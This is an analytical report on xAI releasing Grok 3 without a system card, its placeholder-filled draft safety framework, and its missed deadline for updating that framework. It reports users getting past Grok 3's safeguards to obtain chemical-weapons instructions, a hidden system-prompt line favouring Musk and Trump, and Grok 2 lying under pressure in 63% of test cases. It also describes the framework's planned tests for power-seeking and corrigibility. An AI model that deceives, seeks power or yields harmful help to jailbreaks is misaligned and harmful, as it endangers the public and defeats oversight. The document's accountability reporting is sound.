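# xAI's Grok 3 launch without a system card and its missed safety framework deadline

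## xAI, system cards and safety frameworks

On 17 February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, its most capable language model at the time, and did not publish a system card for it. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found, and by early 2025 the leading developers normally published one with a major release. A week before the launch, xAI had posted a draft safety framework, a policy on severe risks, and said it would publish an updated version within three months. It missed that deadline in May and published the new version in August.

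There are two main explanations for why xAI launched Grok 3 without a system card and missed its safety framework deadline. One is that xAI cut corners because competition had suddenly increased after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 in January 2025. The other is that xAI had always worked this way. To judge between them, it helps to know what system cards and safety frameworks are for and what xAI had promised. It had promised less than some of its critics assume, though still more than one would guess from its conduct.

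### The company

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven AI researchers, and the company released its first model, Grok 1, that November. Grok is the name of both the models and the chatbot that runs on them. xAI built the chatbot into X, the social network (formerly Twitter) that Musk had bought in 2022, and the two companies merged under one holding company in March 2025. Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. xAI was renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Musk announced a second change, to SpaceXSI, in October, according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. The company was called xAI throughout the events discussed here.

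Musk had publicly called AI an existential threat since 2014 and had campaigned for stricter regulation, according to Nolan (2025) in the Fortune article *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. In March 2023, the month he founded xAI, he signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. He has also argued that xAI's stated mission, to "understand the universe", will itself promote safety (*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, from AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices). Given this history, Musk almost certainly knew why outsiders wanted to see test results.

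### System cards and safety frameworks

Some developers say "model card" instead of "system card", and no single standard fixes the contents. A useful official description is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from several companies. The companies undertook to publish reports on significant new models, covering:

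- the safety evaluations they had run, including dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give real help with severe harm such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack;
- limitations in performance that affect what people should use the model for;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

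OpenAI's reporting on biological risk shows how outsiders can use such reports. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says that OpenAI rated its o1-preview model "medium" risk because it could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed the release of models rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Outsiders could compare the rating with the rule and see that the release complied, or examine the tests behind the rating and argue that they were too easy. OpenAI later wrote of deep research, its tool for long research tasks, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Readers could then see that the next risk level was close and ask what safeguards would be ready.

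If a developer publishes no card, outsiders cannot tell whether it tested the model and found little, tested it and found something worrying, or did not test it at all. A card still leaves some doubt, because it is the company's own account and outsiders cannot repeat most of the tests. The White House text also allowed companies to withhold results about dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

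A safety framework is a policy that a company writes in advance to cover its models in general. It states which severe risks the company will test for, what results would be unacceptable, and what the company would do if it got them. Its central element is the threshold, a test result that is supposed to block a release or trigger added safeguards. In the current version of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

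METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. By December 2025 twelve developers had published frameworks, which varied widely. All twelve covered safeguards at deployment, but only nine contained capability thresholds and only nine set conditions for halting a deployment.

Outsiders need a system card to check whether a company follows its safety framework, and they need the framework as a prior standard for judging the card's results. Without that standard, the company can decide after the fact that whatever it found was acceptable. In February 2025, xAI had no system card for Grok 3, and its framework was a draft that it expected to apply only to models not yet in development.

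### The Seoul commitments

xAI had promised to publish a framework nine months earlier. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international summit on AI in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of those listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) are American: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More joined later. The official page for the commitments, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records an addition of names on 7 February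 2025, and Wilhelm (2025), in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, counted twenty signatories that April.

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, also has the full text, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The only commitment with a deadline was that each signatory would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which was held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Some press accounts confuse the two summits and date the Seoul one to February 2025, which makes the promise look new, although xAI had almost nine months to prepare.

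Eight numbered paragraphs set out what the companies' approach should contain. The ones that matter most here are these:

- **Risk assessment.** Signatories assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training.
- **Thresholds.** They set levels at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", explain how they chose those levels, and give specific examples. It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one.
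- **Mitigations.** They explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds and what they will do if a model exceeds them. In the extreme case they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
- **Public transparency.** They are open about how they carry all this out, except where openness would increase risk or would divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. Even then they should share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments.

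The commitments apply to "frontier AI", which the signatories defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The definition does not exempt models already in training when a company writes its framework.

It is less clear whether the Seoul commitments also required a system card. The signatories affirmed a list of "current best practices", including public reporting of a model's capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". That item repeats the heading of one of the 2023 White House commitments almost word for word, but the Seoul text omits the undertaking under that heading to publish a report for each significant release, along with the list of what the report should contain. It also sets no date. Nolan reads the Seoul commitments as covering disclosure of a model's capabilities and transparency about its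 risk assessments, which seems right in substance. Still, the wording is loose enough that it would not have been absurd for xAI to answer that a launch announcement with benchmark scores reported Grok 3's capabilities. That answer would have been much weaker on limitations, inappropriate uses and risk assessment.

The commitments were voluntary and had no legal force. The text provides for no penalties, inspectors or complaints procedure, and it allows a company's approach to "evolve in the future" if the company publicly explains the change and its reasons. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the agreement, said in the UK government's announcement that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said there that the commitments help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Large developers had no legal duty to publish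 a framework and follow it before SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025.

xAI itself set the three-month deadline that it missed in May. In its February draft framework, xAI (2025) wrote that it planned to release an update "within three months". The Seoul commitments required signatories to publish a framework by the Paris summit, but did not require a second version by May. It is unclear from the Seoul text whether an unfinished document counts as a published framework, and so whether the February draft met that requirement. Launching Grok 3 without a system card fell short of industry custom and of a loosely worded pledge.

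### The White House commitments that xAI did not join

xAI never made the more explicit promise to publish reports on new models, which was part of the White House's voluntary commitments. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists the seven companies that accepted the commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

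That is weak evidence of xAI's attitude in 2023, because Musk had announced the company only nine days before the July ceremony and it had no model on the market until November. But the difference matters when comparing xAI with its rivals. When Google or OpenAI released a frontier model and published the card late, critics could cite a specific written pledge. For xAI, they could cite only the vaguer Seoul wording and industry custom. The White House pledge also had a gap, since it applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and a company could always dispute whether a release qualified.

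### DeepSeek-R1 and the order of events

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and it roughly matched OpenAI's months-old o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek let anyone download and reuse the model. It had also put the computing cost of the final training run for R1's underlying model at under $6 million, which excluded earlier research and chip purchases but still looked very small next to American budgets. Western developers had assumed that they had a comfortable lead because of their money and their access to the best chips, which the United States restricted for China. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. The argument that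 R1 contributed to xAI's lapses is based on incentive and timing. Safety testing and reporting take staff and weeks of work, so a company that fears falling behind has a reason to skip them, and Grok 3 came out exactly four weeks after R1. However, we cannot conclude from the timing alone that xAI would have published a system card if R1 had never appeared.

The main dates are as follows.

- **21 May 2024:** xAI and fifteen other companies agree to the Seoul commitments.
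- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1.
- **10 February 2025:** The Paris summit opens, and with it the Seoul deadline falls due. xAI's draft framework bears this date.
- **17 February 2025:** xAI releases Grok 3 without a system card.
- **20 February 2025:** xAI (2025) dates a second version of the draft, again with an update planned within three months.
- **10 May 2025:** Three months have passed since the first version, and xAI has published no update. Counting from the second version moves the date to 20 May and changes nothing else.
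- **9 July 2025:** xAI launches Grok 4, again without a system card.
- **July 2025:** The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), in which a nonprofit concerned with AI risk grades the main developers, urges xAI to strengthen its "current draft safety framework".
- **20 August 2025:** xAI (2025) replaces the draft with a full Risk Management Framework, six months after the draft and about three months late.

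## The release of Grok 3 in February 2025

### The launch

In the week before the launch, Musk told a conference in Dubai that Grok 3 was "scary smart" and had beaten every existing model in xAI's internal tests, NBC DFW reported. That week he also led an investor group that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's board refused. xAI presented Grok 3 on 17 February in a livestream on X. Musk appeared with two of his co-founders, Jimmy Ba and Yuhuai Wu, and the lead engineer, Igor Babuschkin.

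According to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025), the presenters started with benchmark scores, xAI's new data centre and their wish for a chatbot that did not need to be politically correct. They then had Grok 3 solve a physics problem and write a game that combined Tetris with Bejeweled. Musk called the model "an order of magnitude more capable than Grok 2", but warned viewers that it was "kind of a beta" and suggested that anyone who wanted a more polished version wait a week. The reasoning version was still in training, and xAI had pulled a planned voice mode because it was "a little patchy". The launch was also later than the 2024 date xAI had planned, according to Techzine's *xAI presents new flagship model Grok 3*.

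xAI put the unfinished model on sale at once. Subscribers to X's Premium+ plan, at $40 a month, could use it immediately, as could people who subscribed through Grok's own app or website, according to Duffy, in *Elon Musk debuts Grok 3*. The rollout was slower in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Go Grok Yourself* that the vast majority of people who answered his poll had not yet used the model. On 20 February Musk announced that Grok 3 was free to everyone "for a short time", as Engadget's *xAI's Grok 3 is available for free to everyone* (2025) recounts. So the public at large had access three days after the livestream.

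Outside developers had to wait longer for the API, the interface that lets other software use a model, which xAI said it would open "in the coming weeks". The delay affected safety testing as well as business, because researchers need an API to put thousands of test questions to a model. Until it opened, outsiders could do little more than type questions into the chatbot and post the answers.

### Compute, scores and rivals

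Musk said xAI had trained Grok 3 with ten times the computing power of Grok 2. xAI's written announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), instead compares Grok 3's computing power with that of "previous state-of-the-art models", which seems to include rivals' models. xAI did not publish the amount of computing power it used, so outsiders could not check either claim. It did say it had doubled its cluster to train Grok 3, from 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to about 200,000.

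The announcement, dated 19 February, includes a table that compares Grok 3, with its reasoning mode switched off, with four rivals. These are some of the results:

| Test | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.0 (Google) | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.2% | not given | 39.2% | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 75.4% | 64.7% | 59.1% | 53.6% | 65.0% |
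| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.0% | 36.0% | 33.1% | 32.3% | 40.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 43.6% | 44.3% | 24.9% | 38.2% | 28.4% |

xAI reported that Grok 3, with reasoning switched on, scored 84.6% on GPQA and 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, which had come out only a week earlier. xAI got the AIME score using cons@64, a setting in which the model attempts each problem 64 times and its most common answer counts. This makes the score a poor comparison with any score from a single attempt. An early version of Grok 3 had reached first place on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

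DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3. Reports differ on whether xAI compared Grok 3 with R1 itself. Duffy found it unclear how Grok 3 measured up to R1, but TechTarget's *XAI's Grok-3 highlights openness and transparency concerns* and DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 3 Scales Up* list R1 among the reasoning models that Grok 3 outscored. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had early access, also placed Grok 3 slightly ahead of R1, and near OpenAI's strongest models, after about two hours of informal testing. He added that "actual, real evaluations" were still needed.

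DeepSeek was therefore one of the competitors xAI wanted to beat, but there is little evidence that it was the main one. Mowshowitz inferred from the timing that Musk wanted to claim to have the "smartest model in the world" before OpenAI released its next two models, o3 and GPT-4.5. This is a guess, but it would explain why xAI's staff worked through the weekend to launch a model that was still in training.

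### What xAI's announcement left out

xAI used most of the announcement for benchmark scores and sample output, including the full code of a small video game. It also described DeepSearch, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and gave the model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) as a million tokens, or word fragments. Its only remark on safety comes near the end, where xAI mentioned the draft framework of the week before and said it was "particularly interested in accelerating progress in scalable oversight and adversarial robustness during training". Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise models whose work is too difficult to check directly, and adversarial robustness means resistance to the kind of attack that red-teamers try. The sentence expresses an interest in research and gives no result.

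The following are missing altogether:

- any dangerous-capability evaluation, whether in biology, chemistry, cyberattacks or anything else;
- any red-teaming, before or after the launch;
- any safety testing by an outside organisation (the votes on Chatbot Arena measure which answers people like);
- any description of safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering what users type;
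- any account of the model's limitations or of uses to avoid, apart from the warning that it was a beta.

Grok 3 scored 43.6% on SimpleQA, so it answered fewer than half of the short factual questions correctly. Readers could infer this limitation from the score, but xAI did not draw attention to it.

According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, xAI had not disclosed Grok 3's architecture, size, training data or training methods. "There's no transparency into how this thing was made," the analyst Bradley Shimmin told TechTarget after the livestream. xAI let users read the model's reasoning and described Grok 3's mind as "completely open", but *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that the company obscured part of the reasoning to stop competitors from copying the model.

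Labeling Grok 3 a "beta" did not change the risk to the public, which depends on who can use a model and what it can do. The beta status was some reason to delay a system card, because xAI planned frequent updates over the following months and a test result from mid-February might not have held in March. But a developer can deal with that by stating which version it tested, as the company now does. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* specifies that results come from the final deployed version unless otherwise stated. Mowshowitz took xAI to be implying that a launch like this did not count as a release, and noted that OpenAI had argued much the same about models it offered only to customers paying $200 a month. Even if that argument holds for a small group of subscribers, xAI could not use it once Grok 3 was free to everyone.

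### Whether xAI published a card later

xAI appears never to have published a system card for Grok 3. The main reason for doubt is a sentence on its safety page, xAI's *Trust & Safety*, where the company states: "We publish detailed model cards for each of our frontier models". Grok 3 was certainly a frontier model in February 2025, so a reader could reasonably conclude that a card exists. However, the sentence is in the present tense and may refer only to current models, and the other evidence points the other way. AI Lab Watch described the card that xAI published in August 2025, for Grok 4, as the company's first. That rules out a Grok 3 card in the six months after the launch, when it would have been most useful.

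xAI probably did not publish a system card for Grok 3 later either. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November 2025, reuses a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests and credits it to the cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, with no mention of Grok 3. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) includes a transparency report on Grok 3, but the Stanford team prepared it. The team also prepared reports for five other companies in that index, while seven companies submitted their own.

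### The chemical weapons reports

Without a system card, the public learned about Grok 3's safeguards from users who tried to get past them. Mowshowitz quoted one tester who succeeded on the first attempt with an old technique. The report that drew the most attention came from Linus Ekenstam, a software company co-founder and self-described "AI evangelist". According to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, he wrote that Grok 3 had given him hundreds of pages of detailed instructions for making chemical weapons, with lists of suppliers. Other users posted exchanges about illegal drugs, firearms and other weapons.

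In a video described in The Daily Dot's *'Turn it off'*, Ekenstam said that he and about nine others had been trying to reach xAI to get it to remove some of the material or "just turn it off" for a time. xAI responded quickly, and Ekenstam soon reported that it had added guardrails that seemed to be working, although it was "still possible to work around some of it". xAI could do this because it ran Grok 3 on its own servers, whereas DeepSeek could not have made the same change to copies of R1 that people had downloaded.

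These reports are anecdotes, but they are good evidence that the safeguards were weak at launch, because several people described the same kind of failure and xAI evidently agreed that there was something to fix. Musk advertised Grok as less restricted than its rivals, so some of what shocked people was intentional, but help with chemical weapons was not. In the version of its *Draft Risk Management Framework* (2025) dated three days after the launch, xAI wrote that Grok "would apply heightened safeguards" to requests that carried a real risk of contributing to weapons of mass destruction, although the company did not expect the draft to cover Grok 3.

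The reports are much weaker evidence of whether Grok 3 could have helped someone build a weapon. Neither VentureBeat nor The Daily Dot mentions a chemist who checked the instructions, and language models can write long, confident and wrong answers on technical subjects. One user said that Grok had invented and named a chemical weapon, but a chat log cannot show whether such a substance would work or could even exist. A proper dangerous-capability evaluation would have had experts grade the answers, or compared what people could do with and without the model. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* (2025), adds no confirmation because it consists of AI-generated summaries of press articles.

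We also do not know how often the safeguards failed, because people post the alarming answers and rarely the refusals. In one case, Karpathy found Grok 3 too cautious because it responded to a hypothetical moral dilemma with a page-long essay that avoided answering. The refusal test that xAI used for its later models would have given a failure rate. In that test, the model receives a fixed set of requests that violate the company's policy, and a second model grades whether the first one complied.

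xAI may have tested Grok 3 despite its weak safeguards. It may have measured what the model knew about chemistry without checking how easily users could get at that knowledge, or tested an earlier version, since training was continuing. It may also have found the weakness and launched anyway, which would arguably be worse than not looking. Any testing of the safeguards seems likely to have been superficial or to have had little influence on the decision to launch, because red-teamers normally try well-known techniques first. xAI also had a warning in January, before Grok 3 was out, when users complained that Grok would explain how to make homemade explosives, according to The Daily Dot.

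### The instruction about Musk and Trump

Later in the launch week, users posted screenshots in which Grok 3 said that Musk and President Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure", and xAI patched it, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). Users then found a new line in Grok's system prompt, the instructions a company gives a chatbot before any conversation begins: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

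Babuschkin confirmed the line was real. He said an employee had added it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee had come from OpenAI and, he said, had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". Babuschkin added that Musk had played no part and that xAI had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Euronews (2025) found that Grok again named Musk when asked who spread the most disinformation on X.

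Outsiders cannot verify Babuschkin's account, and some users on X did not believe it. Even if it is entirely true, it does not reflect well on xAI. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, responded by asking whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. According to Babuschkin, at least one recent hire could, in a product xAI had just opened to the general public. This is better evidence about xAI's internal controls than anything in the chemical weapons reports, because it comes from the company.

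Babuschkin also argued that the episode showed the system working, since xAI kept its prompts open and users had caught the problem. He had a point, as a company that hid its prompts well might never have had to explain itself. But a prompt that one user extracted on 18 February, and that Mowshowitz reproduced, contained an instruction never to reveal or discuss it. A system card would probably not have prevented the incident, because a card describes the model as tested and the employee changed the prompt after the launch. Preventing it would have required a rule that someone else approve such changes.

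## The draft risk framework and the missed May 2025 date

A week before it launched Grok 3, xAI posted a draft of the framework that was supposed to set its rules on severe risks. The draft is eight pages long, with "DRAFT" printed on each page. It has sensible ideas about what to test and includes some numbers, but very little in it would have constrained xAI in February 2025, and none of it applied to Grok 3.

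### A policy for models that did not exist yet

In the opening paragraph, xAI calls the document a "first draft iteration" that it expects to apply to "future models not currently in development". Grok 3 was in development on 10 February. It went on sale seven days later, while xAI was still training the reasoning version. So the draft did not cover Grok 3 or the model people were already using, Grok 2.

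The draft uses the name "Grok" as shorthand for future systems only, which a reader can easily miss. When it says that Grok "would apply heightened safeguards" to dangerous requests, it describes a model that xAI had not started to build. However, one sentence begins "We train Grok to robustly refuse", and the present tense does not fit a model that nobody was developing yet. xAI was probably describing what it thought it already did.

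xAI also left "in development" undefined. Companies plan a model and collect data for it long before the main training run, so outsiders could not tell whether the draft would cover Grok 4, which came out five months later.

There is a reasonable case for some exemption, because a company cannot monitor a training run it has already finished and new rules usually need a starting date. But neither reason explains why xAI exempted Grok 3 from pre-release tests. Most of the tests in the draft are question sets that other researchers had already published, and a company can easily run them on a finished model. xAI may have run them on Grok 3, but the draft contains no scores for any version of Grok, only comparison scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 and human experts.

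### The tests and the placeholder thresholds

xAI divided the severe risks into malicious use and loss of control. Malicious use means people using the model for mass violence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. xAI said it would focus on requests with a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of catastrophe, meaning that more than 100 people die or the damage exceeds $1 billion. For these risks it listed six tests, each with a threshold and a score for comparison:

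| Test | What the model has to do | Threshold in the draft | Comparison score in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answer questions on practical laboratory work with viruses | X% (e.g. 15%) | 22.1% for expert virologists; 35.4% for the best models of January 2025 |
| WMDP-Bio | Answer multiple-choice questions related to hazardous biology | X% (e.g. 65%) | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
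| ProtocolQA | Work out how to repair a faulty laboratory procedure | X% (e.g. 50%) | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench | Find the one serious mistake in a laboratory procedure | X% (e.g. 20%) | 38.4% for the average expert |
| Cybench | Solve professional-level hacking challenges | X% (e.g. 30%) | 35% for the leading model of 2024 |
| WMDP-Cyber | Answer multiple-choice questions related to hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | X% (e.g. 50%) | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

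The X is in the original. xAI wrote that it intended to choose the tests and set the thresholds "in a future version", so the figures in brackets are only illustrations. The draft also shows signs of haste, since xAI describes BioLP-bench as open-ended on one page and as multiple-choice two pages later.

The suggested limit on the virology test was 15%. The best models of January 2025 scored 35.4%, more than twice the limit and above the 22.1% that expert virologists averaged on questions in their own specialities. If the limit applied to what a model can do before any safeguards, every model at the level of the best ones was already over it. Grok 3 probably would have been too, since xAI advertised it as stronger than its rivals.

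The limit might instead apply after safeguards, so that refusals lower the score. A model capable of 35.4% would then have to withhold nearly three in five of its correct answers. xAI seems to have intended something like this, because it wrote that it would count safeguards as adequate only if the model's scores were "within stated thresholds". AI Lab Watch found the point ambiguous and objected that a score taken after safeguards would be the wrong measure, because once a model has dangerous knowledge, what matters is how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

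This objection seems right. A model that refuses plainly worded virology questions could score 5% on the test and still score 35% when used by anyone who knows a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards). xAI said it would also have red teams attack the safeguards, but it set no threshold for the result.

In the other rows too, every comparison score from an AI model is above the suggested limit. GPT-4, which exceeded both WMDP limits, was almost two years old by then. xAI would not have picked these numbers if it wanted limits it would never reach. But it may have given them little thought, since it had not committed to any of them.

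Loss of control means a model acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. xAI conceded that its plans for this risk were "not yet fully developed". It proposed two kinds of test, one of which was MASK, which compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. The example threshold was lying in less than 50% of cases. That is a lenient standard for honesty, but xAI's existing model, Grok 2, would have failed it, because it lied in 63% of cases according to figures that AI Lab Watch quotes.

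The other kind of test is meant to measure what a model values, for instance how closely its preferences correlate with how much power it would gain. xAI suggested a correlation below zero for coercive power, meaning the model tends to prefer outcomes that give it less of that power. It suggested a correlation below 0.5 for non-coercive power and for spreading AIs similar to itself. It also suggested a score above 0.2 for corrigibility, roughly a model's willingness to let people change its values. xAI gave no comparison scores for any of these, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.2 is hard or easy to reach.

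The draft's use of numbers was unusual and potentially its best feature. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safety frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. In the March 2025 edition of its comparison, METR singled out xAI and the coding company Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A benchmark score is only a rough proxy for risk, but outsiders can check whether a model has exceeded a number much more easily than whether it provides "meaningful" help to a terrorist, provided the number is specified and not left as "X".

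### What xAI said it would do, intended to do and might do

xAI chose its verbs carefully enough that they are worth sorting. It wrote that it "will" do only a few things of substance:

- have internal and qualified external red teams attack the model's safeguards;
- make any material changes to the tests or thresholds public "within a reasonable period";
- let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation.

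xAI also said it "will explore" several ideas, including an ID system for AI agents that act on the internet. For emergencies, it listed steps such as notifying law enforcement, cutting off the users involved and temporarily shutting down the system. It worded the individual steps firmly ("we would immediately notify") but introduced the list as steps it would "potentially" take.

The draft says xAI "intends" to take most of the measures a reader would expect in a safety framework. These include running the tests on future models before public release, building in adequate safeguards before general availability, protecting the model from theft by "a motivated non-state actor", and naming a "risk owner" for each main area of risk. xAI committed even less firmly to specific safeguards, which it listed as examples that it "may potentially utilize". They were training the model to refuse, filtering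 inputs and outputs, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something hazardous.

The draft lists benchmark results among the information that xAI "may" publish after major releases, possibly with redactions. The entry on those results refers to sharing them with "relevant audiences", which need not include the public. So even if xAI had applied the draft to Grok 3, it could have launched the model without a system card and still complied. The missing card and the weak framework were separate failures, and xAI could have fixed either one without the other.

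xAI also wrote that it intended to use "tiered availability", under which it might offer the full abilities of a future model only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. It released Grok 3 in nearly the opposite way. Musk made it free to everyone on 20 February, the date of the second version of the draft.

The draft framework contained hardly anything that an outsider could accuse xAI of breaking. Cautious wording is normal in a first draft, though, and the stated intention to test models before release has some value.

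### The version of 20 February

The two versions of the draft differ only in a corrected heading number and a sentence about exceptions. In the 10 February version, xAI allowed the model to answer dangerous requests from vetted and highly trusted users, such as outside safety auditors. In the 20 February version, xAI added an exception, not limited to trusted users, for requests covering "information that is already readily and easily available, including by an internet search".

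There is a good argument for the exception, because refusing to give an answer that a search engine gives in seconds protects nobody and annoys students, journalists and doctors. But a model can add danger without revealing any secret. Someone who wants to make a weapon may be able to find each fact separately and still not know which sources to trust or what order to do things in. xAI recognised in both versions of the framework that models could "help automate bottlenecks to weapons development". A strict reader could say that instructions assembled from twenty scattered sources are not "readily and easily available", so the exception does not cover them. xAI did not say which reading it meant, and it kept the exception when it replaced the draft in August.

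xAI gave no reason for the change, which came three days after Grok 3's launch. The company may have noticed an omission. There is no evidence that it added the exception to allow answers Grok 3 was already giving, and the exception could not have excused those answers anyway, because the draft did not apply to Grok 3.

### The draft compared with the Seoul commitments

The table below compares the draft with the commitments xAI made in Seoul. Its verdicts, some of them debatable, are based on AGORA's copy of the full text.

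| Commitment | What the draft contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework by the summit | A draft, dated the opening day | Met, if a draft counts |
| I. Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Intention to test future models before public release; nothing on tests during training; exemption for models in development | Partly met |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain them | Placeholders, with no explanation of how xAI chose the examples | Not met |
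| III. Explain how the company will choose and apply safeguards | A list of possible safeguards, without saying when each would apply | Partly met |
| IV. Set out what happens if a model exceeds a threshold, including not deploying it | Emergency steps for a system in use; no commitment to hold back a release | Not met |
| V. Keep improving tests and safeguards | Intention to review the tests regularly; invitation to researchers to contribute better ones | Partly met |
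| VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Intention to name risk owners; anonymous reporting by staff; nothing on resources | Partly met |
| VII. Be publicly transparent about carrying this out | A list of things xAI may publish | Not met |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part | External red teams; possible access for government agencies to unredacted documents; no outside check on whether xAI follows the framework | Partly met |

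The verdict on thresholds is harsher than METR's because METR checked only whether each framework contained certain elements. It looked for nine and credited xAI with five: thresholds, protection of the model from theft, safeguards at deployment, a testing schedule and a policy on updates. Under the Seoul commitments, however, signatories had to "set out" thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and xAI stated in the draft that it had not yet set its own.

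The most serious gap is under IV, because a threshold has little effect unless the company must do something when a model crosses it. METR likewise found no conditions for halting deployment in xAI's draft, although eight of the twelve frameworks it examined had them. xAI came closest to setting such a condition in the sentence about when safeguards are adequate, but then added that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark. Its example was a model that poses a high risk of cyberattacks but helps defenders more than attackers. Such a case is possible, and a framework could allow for it by saying who makes the judgement and on what evidence, but xAI specified neither. It could therefore have released a model that exceeded even strict thresholds without departing from the draft.

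On safeguards, "partly met" may be generous. The press report *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) states that xAI did not explain in the draft how it would identify and implement safeguards. xAI named some plausible techniques but gave no method for choosing between them.

Many other signatories also fell short. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit that tracks AI companies' promises, reported on 19 February that ten of the original sixteen, including xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments. Some had published nothing. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight of what were by then twenty signatories as having broken the commitment to publish. That count may be slightly too high, because METR notes that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents. By posting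 even an incomplete draft on time, xAI did more than the companies that posted nothing.

### The three-month deadline

In the first paragraph of both versions of the draft, xAI wrote, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." This sentence, which caused xAI trouble in May, is the draft's only commitment with a date. Because "plan" is weaker than "will", xAI could say that it had never strictly promised anything. Still, it had chosen to publish a date when nobody required one, and it had left its thresholds to "a future version", so readers could reasonably expect the update to contain them.

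Press accounts overstated xAI's commitment. Çelebi wrote on 14 May that xAI had missed its deadline for a "finalized" framework, but xAI had spoken only of an updated version. A second draft that replaced the Xs with numbers would have been enough, and arguably so would something less. The miss is harder to excuse because the commitment was so small.

xAI evidently did not regard the version of 20 February as the update that would meet its deadline. Although that version updated the draft within ten days, xAI still called it the "first draft iteration" and repeated the sentence about three months.

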